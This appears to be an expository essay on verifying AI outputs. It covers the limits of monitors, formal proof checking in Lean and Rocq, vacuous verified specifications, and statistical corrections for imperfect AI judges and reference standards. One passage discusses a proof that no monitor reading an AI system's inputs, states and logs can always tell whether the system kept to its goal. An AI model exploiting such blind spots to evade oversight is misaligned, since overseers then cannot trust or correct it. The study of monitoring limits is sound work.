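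Gravitational-wave detectors eventually passed a test like Hacking's, but with no shared preparation. On 17 August 2017 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded waves from two merging neutron stars, and 1.7 seconds after the merger the Fermi satellite recorded a short burst of gamma rays. Fermi detects roughly 40 such bursts a year, so the chance of an unrelated one arriving within those 1.7 seconds is about 1 in 460,000.

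Statisticians can estimate the error rates of several checkers from their pattern of agreement, but they have to assume something about how many errors the checkers share. Two AI judges trained on similar text may share many errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between Hacking's two microscopes, which work on different physical principles.

### Two cases with the same record

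No amount of agreement can settle some questions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that reads every input, intermediate state, output and log available to an AI system still can't always tell whether the system has kept to its goal. The paper uses a bibliography entry to illustrate why.

A reference lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it can look the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Suppose the text of the citing paper is identical in two cases, but the cited paper exists in only one of them. A checker that reads only the citing paper has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one. A second checker that reads the same text doesn't help, because it has the same input, so someone has to search the literature to find out whether the cited paper exists.

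The Hubble mirror fits this pattern. A good mirror measured with a good null corrector would have produced the same light fringes as the faulty mirror did with the faulty corrector. Opticians could not have told the two cases apart from photographs of the fringes, but measuring the position of the corrector's lens would have revealed the fault.

The proof rules out only a monitor that is never wrong, and only where both situations could occur. An imperfect monitor could still flag references with impossible page numbers, for example, but miss plausible fakes.

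The paper's title suggests more about human judgment than the argument supports, since the argument applies equally to people and programs. A human reviewer who reads only the bibliography can't tell whether a cited work exists, but a program that searches a library catalogue can. Li and colleagues accept that developers can automate such checks once they have validated them. The catalogue must also be trustworthy, because if it contains a fake entry, the search will return the same result whether the cited work is real or fake.

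Their case for human judgment also needs the premise that AI systems serve human purposes, which only people or institutions may set or revise. If that premise holds, a person or institution has to authorise the standard, but it doesn't follow that people are better at checking. The paper itself cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

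### Proof checkers

A formal proof is unusual because its text contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid. In a system such as Lean, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The search software or AI model that produces the proof can make any number of mistakes without harm, because the kernel rejects a proof with an invalid step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they hallucinate.

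This leaves far less to trust, but the kernel could still have a bug, so developers write several independent kernels and run them on the same proof. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that one kernel alone would miss. The axioms also have to be acceptable, and the formal statement has to mean what people think it means.

Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines of Lean, shows how much reading this can save. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only three standard axioms and that the company ran two independent external checkers on it. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, a separate program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A sceptic can therefore concentrate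 on the statement, its definitions and the checkers without reading the 13 million lines.

Mistakes in the theorem statement are common. About 38 (13%) of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

Software has the same weakness. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They followed a published method whose example prompt put no condition on a program's result. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of those it accepted had no such condition. Only 1.9% tied their result to a requirement defined in the specification. Some of the others may have stated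 a sensible condition in another form, and the verifier still proved basic properties, such as that the programs finish running.

A condition can also be too weak. In the paper's example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. When Vempaty and colleagues used their own method, which ties every program to a defined requirement, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

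### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can only try some inputs, but a proof can cover all of them up to a stated size. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions that lead to the limits in the right-hand column.

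| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code | 239 entry points, some in libraries that Claude had patched | Functions that no entry point reaches; the unpatched versions |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether the output is correct, unless an assertion tests it |
| Machine | A single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, several threads, errors in the model |

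The third row matters most to someone who wants to know whether a library works. A compression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it could satisfy the specification. The guarantee is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used libexpat.

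Claude's proofs are about the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But the proofs don't apply to the x86 processors in most servers, because the compiler produces different instructions for them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes an effort to prove properties of x86 programs directly, which also avoids having to trust the compiler.

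An experiment on a different verified program shows what can go wrong in the parts a proof takes for granted. AI agents had written a compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing its output always returns the original data, for inputs under a gigabyte. The proof didn't require the output to be smaller than the input. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having Claude attack the program with 105 million test runs. These exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did expose a crash in the unproven code that reads archive files and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the underlying code that allocates memory for every Lean program. A malformed 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow.

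## Correcting results for a checker's known errors

An AI judge that grades thousands of answers will misgrade many of them, so the share it passes will usually differ from the share that are right. If people know how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones, they can work out the share that are right from the share it passes. They estimate these error rates on a calibration set, whose labels they assume are correct.

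### Working back to the true pass rate

Let θ (theta) be the share of a system's outputs that are really sound, with *a* and *r* again standing for the checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The checker passes a share 1 − *r* of the sound outputs and a share *a* of the faulty ones, so the observed pass rate is

*p* = θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a*

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

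Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to help epidemiologists estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. The judge in their main example accepts 30% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.3) and rejects 10% of right ones (*r* = 0.1). A system that is right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, and the correction recovers (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%.

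The size and direction of the distortion depend on the system. With the same judge, a system that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. As a system improves, the judge has fewer faulty outputs to wrongly accept and more sound ones to wrongly reject. The errors cancel out at θ = *a*/(*a* + *r*), here 0.75. The judge inflates scores below that point and deflates them above it.

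The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are. It shrinks every true difference between two systems to 60% of its size, because 1 − *a* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, is 0.6. *J* is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes faulty outputs as often as sound ones. If *J* is 0, the pass rate contains no information about θ, and the correction would divide by zero.

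### How uncertain the corrected score is

A corrected score has two sources of uncertainty. The test set is only a sample of what the system might produce, and people have only estimated *a* and *r*. If the test set has *n* outputs and the calibration set has *m*₀ faulty and *m*₁ sound items, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + θ²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *a* − *r*)²

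The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs and passes 60% of them. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 57% to 63% and misses the true value of 50%. With 100 calibration items of each kind, the interval for the corrected score runs from about 40% to 60%, which is more than three times as wide but includes the true value. Grading a million outputs instead of 1,000 would only narrow the corrected interval to about 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration labels.

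Lee and colleagues found that about 200 labelled items gave an interval narrower than 10 percentage points in one case where the judge passed 30% of the outputs. That case is unusually easy because a judge with *a* = 0.3 would pass 30% of the outputs even if none were sound, so the estimate is close to zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At θ = 0.5, the same judge would require about 640 labels by the formula above. A team could get the same precision without the judge by having people grade 384 random outputs.

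A corrected judge may not save any work. Lee and colleagues show that when the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can beat grading by people alone only if both rates are below about 15%. Even when both are 10%, it helps only for systems whose true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. At those error rates, if a system is right 90% of the time, the human labels are more useful for estimating its pass rate directly than for measuring the judge's errors.

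Choosing how many faulty and sound items to label can improve the correction. When the error rates are small, the best ratio of faulty to sound calibration items is roughly (1/*p* − 1)√(*a*/*r*). If the judge passes 30% of the outputs (*p* = 0.3) and wrongly accepts three times as often as it wrongly rejects (*a*/*r* = 3), the best ratio is about four faulty items for each sound one. A team can label ten of each first to roughly estimate *a* and *r*, then decide how to divide the rest.

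Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

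### Subtracting the average bias

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's pass rate without needing *a* and *r*. People label a random sample of the system's outputs, subtract the true pass rate on that sample from the judge's, and then subtract the difference from the judge's pass rate on all the other outputs.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 200 and find that 52% are sound, while the judge passes 62% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is about 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%. This works whatever causes the judge's errors, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs people want to know about.

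The estimated bias is noisy too, and a poor judge can add more noise than information. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ (lambda):

estimate = true pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate elsewhere − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well the verdicts predict the labels. For a judge with *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1 and a system with θ = 0.5, the best λ is about 0.625 when there are far more judged outputs than labels. The estimate above would then be 52 + 0.625 × (60 − 62) = 50.75%.

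The table compares the methods for that judge and system, with an unlimited supply of judged outputs.

| Method | 95% interval with 200 labels | Labels for ±5 points | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no judge | ±6.9 points | 384 | Labels are a random sample of the system's outputs |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.9 points | 640 | *a* and *r* are the same as in the calibration set |
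| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points | 292 | Labels are a random sample of the system's outputs |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±5.5 points | 240 | Labels are a random sample of the system's outputs |

The order of the last three rows holds in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. This is because the correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy and ignores their direct evidence of how many sampled outputs are sound. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information and reaches the lowest variance possible with these data.

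The difference can be large when the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, used 10% of them as labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Both judges predicted the votes poorly, with a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which ruled out almost nothing, and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. But by the usual formula for a proportion, the 41 to 49 votes used as labels would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points on their own, so the judges seem to have added nothing with so few labels.

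### When the system changes

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to measure a judge's error rates once and use the result for every later model. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this, unlike prediction-powered inference. That advantage could outweigh the correction's higher variance.

Suppose people test a judge on an old system that is right 80% of the time, and find that it passes 30% of faulty outputs and rejects 10% of sound ones. The judge passes 78% of the old system's outputs, so its average bias is −2 points. With the same error rates, it passes 60% of outputs from a new system that is right 50% of the time. Subtracting the old bias gives 62%, which is worse than no correction, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 50%. The average bias depends on how many outputs are faulty, but the formula uses separate error rates for faulty and sound outputs.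 Lee and colleagues simulated a new system that was right half the time and varied the old system's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

They assumed, however, that *a* and *r* were the same for both systems. That covers a system that makes more mistakes, but not one that makes different mistakes. If the new system's wrong answers are more persuasive and *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the judge passes 65% of its outputs and the correction gives 58% instead of 50%. In general, if *a* rises by Δ*a* and *r* by Δ*r*, the corrected score is off by

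[(1 − θ)Δ*a* − θΔ*r*] / *J*

where *J* is the value from the old calibration. With a weaker judge whose *J* was 0.2, the same change in *a* would cause an error of 25 points.

Comparisons between systems are even more fragile. If people use one pair of error rates for two systems, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by *J*. The correction therefore cannot change which system comes first, and if the judge has ranked them wrongly, it makes the worse system's lead look larger.

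Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting for a judge's errors made a comparison between two models less accurate. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers and put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

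Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference can reuse old labels without bias only if λ equals 1/*J*, which turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen correction. Any method that reuses the labels this way depends on the same assumption about *a* and *r*.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for different types of output, such as short and long answers. This helps if the differences between types account for the change in the judge's errors, but it requires many labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a version of this method on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, by sorting their runs into 48 groups based on length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels from earlier runs, only 21% of a new agent's runs, on average, fell into groups with at least five labels of each kind, and the estimates were off by 18.8 points. With 4,800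 labels, they were still off by 7.7 points. A method that used labels for a random 12% of the new agent's own runs was off by about 2 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore stays valid on new data only if the change is in how often the system is right. To check whether *a* and *r* have changed, a team needs labels from the new system, and it could use those labels for prediction-powered inference. Old error rates save work only if the team has already checked that they hold steady across similar systems.

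### Why agreement is a weak measure

Developers often justify using an AI judge by citing how often it agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this agreement rate guarantees little.

Let *g* be the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the truth. If all the judge's errors are false acceptances, it overstates the system's score by 1 − *g*, and if all are false rejections, it understates the score by the same amount. A judge with 90% agreement could therefore give a system that is right 70% of the time any score from 60% to 80%. It might also rank two systems wrongly even if they were almost 20 points apart, because their scores could be off by 10 points in opposite directions. To guarantee the right order for systems one point apart, the judge would need more than 99.5% agreement on both.

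A judge can even reverse the ranking of systems that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, gets 800 right, and marks other systems' answers correct when they match its own. System A gets the same 800 right and 50 more, so its true score is 85%. System B gets the same 800 right and 150 more, so its true score is 95%. Both match the judge on those 800 questions. The judge is wrong on the other 200, so a system matches it there only by also being wrong. A is wrong on 150 of them and B on 50, so the judge gives A a score of 95% and B a score of 85%.

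The full reversal requires systems that are right wherever the judge is right, and questions with only two possible answers. Real systems don't fit this pattern exactly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which Llama's own accuracy was 79%. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, kept the models almost perfectly in order. For ranking, it is more important that a judge's errors affect all systems alike than that the judge makes few errors.

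High agreement can also come from a judge that provides no information. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time. A judge that ignores the answers and passes a random 90% of them agrees 82% of the time, and its average score matches the system's true accuracy. Both judges have a *J* of 0, which shows that their verdicts are uninformative. Reporting *a* and *r* separately is more useful than reporting agreement, and Fiedler recommends reporting both, with confidence intervals, for each system the judge grades.

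### The factor-of-two limit

Labels can remove a judge's bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The limit comes from the correlation between true and judged scores. Give each output a true score of 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and a judged score of 1 or 0 according to the verdict. If the correlation between the two is ρ (rho), then ρ² is the share of the variance in the true scores that the verdicts account for. Even with unlimited verdicts, people must still use labels to estimate the rest. The best possible correction makes *n* labels worth

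*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.375, so each label is worth 1.6, which is why the tuned method needed 240 labels instead of 384.

A short argument shows why ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the system. The true scores have a variance of θ(1 − θ). Take all the outputs that received the same verdict, and suppose the verdict is wrong for a share *w* of them, where *w* is at most one half. The true scores within that group have a variance of *w*(1 − *w*), which is at least *w*/2. Averaged over passes and fails, the variance that the verdicts leave unexplained is therefore at least half the judge's overall error rate. If the judge errs at least as often as the system, that error rate is at least 1 − θ, so the unexplained variance is at least (1 − θ)/2. Dividing by the total variance gives

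unexplained share ≥ 1/(2θ) ≥ 1/2

The paper's full proof also covers judges for which one kind of verdict is wrong more often than right.

If a system is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, the unexplained share is at least 1/1.8, or 56%. A team that would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 556. The team could save close to half of its labels only if both the judge and the system were nearly perfect.

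In practice the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, the value of a label more than doubled only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers and experts supplied the labels, a label's value never doubled. These models are old, but the proof depends only on how accurate the judge is compared with the system.

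The result applies only to outputs that are either right or wrong, and to labels for a random sample of them. Dorner and colleagues extend it to judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, though only for prediction-powered inference. The most important condition is that judging is about as hard as doing the task, as when a judge marks an exam by answering the questions itself. The limit doesn't apply when checking is much easier, as with a factorisation. If a judge makes only a fifth as many errors as the system, a label could be worth up to ten labels. Using a judge therefore saves the fewest labels for new models that are better than any available judge, which are the ones developers most want to evaluate.

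### Working with bounds on the error rates

If people know only a range for each error rate, they can calculate a range for θ. Suppose the judge passes 60% of outputs, *a* lies between 0.25 and 0.35, and *r* lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The highest *a* and the lowest *r* give the lowest θ, (0.60 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35 − 0.05) = 42%. The opposite combination gives the highest, 58%. More verdicts from the judge wouldn't narrow this range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how to derive such bounds without assuming that different judges, or different prompts to one judge, make independent errors.

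Bounds can also improve a single best estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, *a* and *r* together, but allows the error rates to vary only within ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This prevents a few odd labels from producing absurd estimates of the judge's error rates. On a set of chatbot answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Applying it separately to groups of answers, divided by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce.

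Constraining *a* and *r* to ranges introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which someone fixes *a* and *r* at slightly wrong values. The reduction in noise can more than make up for the bias when there are few labels. As more labels are added, the noise disappears but the bias remains, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a mistake in *r* distorts the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in *a*, because there are 19 sound outputs for every faulty one.

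Safety decisions often require a yes or no instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a system's failure rate is below a stated limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the judge has *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05. The judge would flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% of outputs from a system exactly at the limit, so a system passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. The required margin depends on the uncertainty in the test set and in both error rates.

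With 10,000 judged outputs and 500 labelled ones, of which 25 are faulty, Feng and colleagues' formula passes a system only if the judge flags fewer than about 7.5% of outputs. This threshold keeps the chance of approving a system at the limit to 5%. A system with a true failure rate of about 3.0% then has an even chance of passing. If people knew *a* and *r* exactly, a system with a failure rate of 4.4% would have the same chance. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the loss caused by having to estimate these error rates. The 500 labels alone would give a system with a failure rate of 3.4% an even chance, so using the judge makes the test worse in this example. They also derive how good a judge must be to improve the test. In their experiments, versions of prediction-powered inference were better at recognising safe systems, but they prefer explicit error rates because people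 can use them to see what is wrong with a judge and to choose another.

All of these corrections rely on at least some trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a judge that compares answers in pairs. If long answers win more often, they may be better, or the judge may prefer length. A model that gives each answer a quality score and the judge a preference for length can fit the verdicts equally well either way, because lowering the preference and raising the scores of all the long answers leaves every prediction unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Statistical software still produces a "debiased" ranking, but only because someone has assumed that length and quality are unrelated. A few trusted labels can show whether the correction helps. Another solution is to write the same content in a short and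 a long version and have the judge compare both with other answers. Any difference between the two versions' results must then come from length.

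## Estimating a checker's errors without a perfect reference

Another imperfect checker often supplies the labels in a calibration set, and people then count its mistakes against the checker they are testing.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and the reference misses 10% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 90 faulty items and 45 sound ones, or 135 in total. A perfect checker would flag exactly the 100 faulty items. Only 90 of those are among the reference's 135, so the perfect checker would seem to catch just 67% of faults. The 10 faulty items that the reference missed would look like false alarms.

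The distortion is largest when faults are rare. If half the items were faulty, the same reference would flag 450 faulty items and 25 sound ones, and the perfect checker would seem to catch 450 of those 475, or about 95%.

A faulty reference can also make a checker look better than it is. A checker that copied every verdict of the reference would score 100%, although it misses a tenth of the faults. Another checker with the same two error rates, but with errors unrelated to the reference's, would seem to catch only 62% of the faults. A faulty reference can distort comparisons between checkers too. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two medical tests only when one test shared many of the reference's errors and the other didn't.

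Laboratories diagnose infection with campylobacter, a common cause of diarrhoea, by growing the bacteria from a stool sample. This method, called culture, can miss infections because too much contact with air can stop the bacteria growing. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) used five tests on 623 samples to estimate that culture detects only about 82% of infections. All the newer tests looked less accurate when culture was the reference than in an analysis that allowed for culture's errors.

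### When the reference's error rates are known

If people know the reference's false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *r*, they can undo the distortion. Let *F* be the number of items the new checker flags and *B* the number that both flag. Then

faulty items the new checker caught = (*B* − *rF*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

For the perfect checker, this gives (90 − 0.05 × 100)/0.85 = 100. Applying the correction for pass rates to the reference's flags gives (135 − 0.05 × 1,000)/0.85 = 100 faulty items in total, so the checker caught all of them.

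The formula assumes that the two checkers' errors are unrelated, and even a slight overlap can distort its estimate. A new checker might also miss 10 faults and wrongly flag 45 sound items. If it shares two of those misses and eight of those false alarms with the reference, both checkers flag the same 90 items, and the formula estimates that the new checker catches 98% of faults instead of 90%. For the checker that copies the reference, the formula gives 151 caught faults out of 100, an impossible result that at least makes the error visible.

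Usually people know the reference's error rates only roughly. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026) evaluates software for detecting strokes in head scans, with radiologists' agreed verdicts as the reference. The researchers recalculated the software's accuracy for 50,000 random pairs of radiologist error rates and discarded the pairs that implied a negative number of patients. They also reported the share of pairs they kept, because many impossible results would suggest that the assumed rates were wrong.

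### Composite references and panels

A composite reference combines the results of several imperfect checkers by a rule fixed in advance. The new checker must not be one of them, because it would then be compared partly with its own results. The table uses the same 1,000 items and assumes that every component checker has the error rates above and errs independently.

| Reference | Faults missed | Sound items flagged | Faults a perfect checker seems to catch | Sound items it seems to flag |
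|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Flags if either of two does | 1% | 9.8% | 53% | 0.1% |
| Flags if both of two do | 19% | 0.3% | 97% | 2.1% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 94% | 0.3% |

Adding a second checker can make the reference worse. Counting an item as faulty when either checker flags it catches almost every fault but nearly doubles the false alarms. With 900 sound items, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra faults caught, so the best rule for combining the checkers depends on the base rate of faults.

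A panel of experts can weigh evidence that no fixed rule covers. But panels usually have to answer yes or no, and Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) warn in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* that this can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Suppose the evidence gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of having a disease, and the panel sensibly answers "yes" every time. About 30 of its labels would be wrong, so a perfect new test would seem to miss about 30 cases.

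### Re-testing only the disagreements

Re-testing every item with a better checker is expensive, so laboratories often re-test only the items on which the new checker and the reference disagree. This is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and it favours the new checker.

A checker that flags half of all items at random catches 50% of the faults in the example. It and the reference both flag about 45 faulty items and 22 sound ones, and both pass 5 faulty ones. Even a perfect re-test leaves those 27 shared mistakes uncorrected, because only disagreements are re-tested. By the revised labels, about 117 items are faulty and the checker flagged 72 of them, so it seems to catch 62%.

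Re-testing only the disagreements can turn them into agreements, but it cannot turn agreements into disagreements, so the new checker's score can rise but not fall. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this method. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, also describes its problems in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Laboratories still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026), researchers investigated 62 discrepant results and could not resolve 34. After the investigation, the new test's agreement with positive reference results rose to 95.3%.

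AI developers would make the same mistake if they compared an AI judge with human labels, reviewed only the disagreements, and corrected the labels wherever the judge turned out to be right.

*Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops Meier's 1998 suggestion to fix the problem by also re-testing a random sample of the agreements. In the example, the random checker and the reference agree on about 500 items. Re-testing 50 of these would reveal two or three shared mistakes on average, and multiplying the number found by ten gives an estimate of the total.

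### Inferring error rates from agreement

A latent class model estimates the error rates of several checkers together, without treating any of them as the truth. "Latent" means that nobody observes whether an item is faulty. The simplest version assumes that the checkers' errors are independent given whether the item is faulty, so a second checker is just as likely to catch a faulty item that the first missed as one that the first caught.

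The data can determine the error rates only if there are at least as many free counts as unknowns. Three checkers can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an item. Seven of the eight counts are free to vary, since they must all add up to the number of items. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each checker. Two checkers produce only three free counts for five unknowns. But two checkers can be enough if both check items from two populations with different base rates, as Hui and Walter showed in 1980. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains their result.

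| Design | Free counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two checkers, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three checkers, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four checkers, one population | 15 | 9 |

The pattern of agreement carries this information because good checkers agree with each other more often than chance would explain. With *b* for the base rate and *J* for 1 − *a* − *r*, the independence assumption implies that for any two checkers

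share both flag − (share 1 flags × share 2 flags) = *b*(1 − *b*)*J*₁*J*₂

Suppose the left-hand side is 0.072 for checkers 1 and 3, and 0.064 for checkers 2 and 3. Dividing the first by the second cancels everything except *J*₁/*J*₂, which is 1.125. This shows, without any true labels, that checker 1 is better than checker 2. Separating the base rate from the error rates also requires the three-way pattern of verdicts.

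Swapping the labels "faulty" and "sound" everywhere, and changing the error rates to match, always gives an equally good fit to the data. Researchers resolve this ambiguity by assuming that at least one checker is better than chance.

Hui and Walter's design also requires each checker to have the same error rates in both populations. For example, when two AI judges check the outputs of a weak model and a strong one, the estimates will be wrong if the strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The base rates must differ too, since a second population with the same base rate would add no new information. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the base rates are similar.

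Even when the assumptions hold, this approach needs more items than a comparison with a trusted reference. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* recommends starting with a small pilot that uses the best available reference. The pilot's results can make the later estimates more precise.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a practical way to fit such a model. It alternates between estimating which items are faulty and estimating how good the checkers are. The table shows eight items that checkers A, B and C have judged. The last three columns give the estimated probability that each item is faulty.

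| Items | A | B | C | Start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2, 3 | Flag | Flag | Pass | 67% | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | Flag | Pass | Flag | 67% | 68% | 0% |
| 5, 6 | Pass | Pass | Flag | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| 7, 8 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0% | 5% | 0% |

1. Start with the share of checkers that flagged each item. These probabilities add up to 3.67 faulty items out of eight, a base rate of 46%.
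2. Estimate each checker's error rates, counting each item partly as faulty and partly as sound. The four items that A flagged have probabilities adding up to 3, so A catches 3/3.67 = 82% of faults. They also contain the equivalent of one sound item out of 4.33, so A flags 23% of sound items. By the same method, B catches 64% and flags 15%, and C catches 64% and flags 38%.
3. Recalculate each item's probability from these rates. For items 2 and 3, which A and B flagged and C passed, the weight for "faulty" is 0.46 × 0.82 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.087, and the weight for "sound" is 0.54 × 0.23 × 0.15 × 0.62 = 0.012. The probability is 0.087/(0.087 + 0.012) = 88%.
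4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Items 2, 3 and 4 all began with two votes out of three. After one round, items 2 and 3 are ahead of item 4 because B wrongly flags fewer sound items than C. Later rounds overturn the majority vote on item 4.

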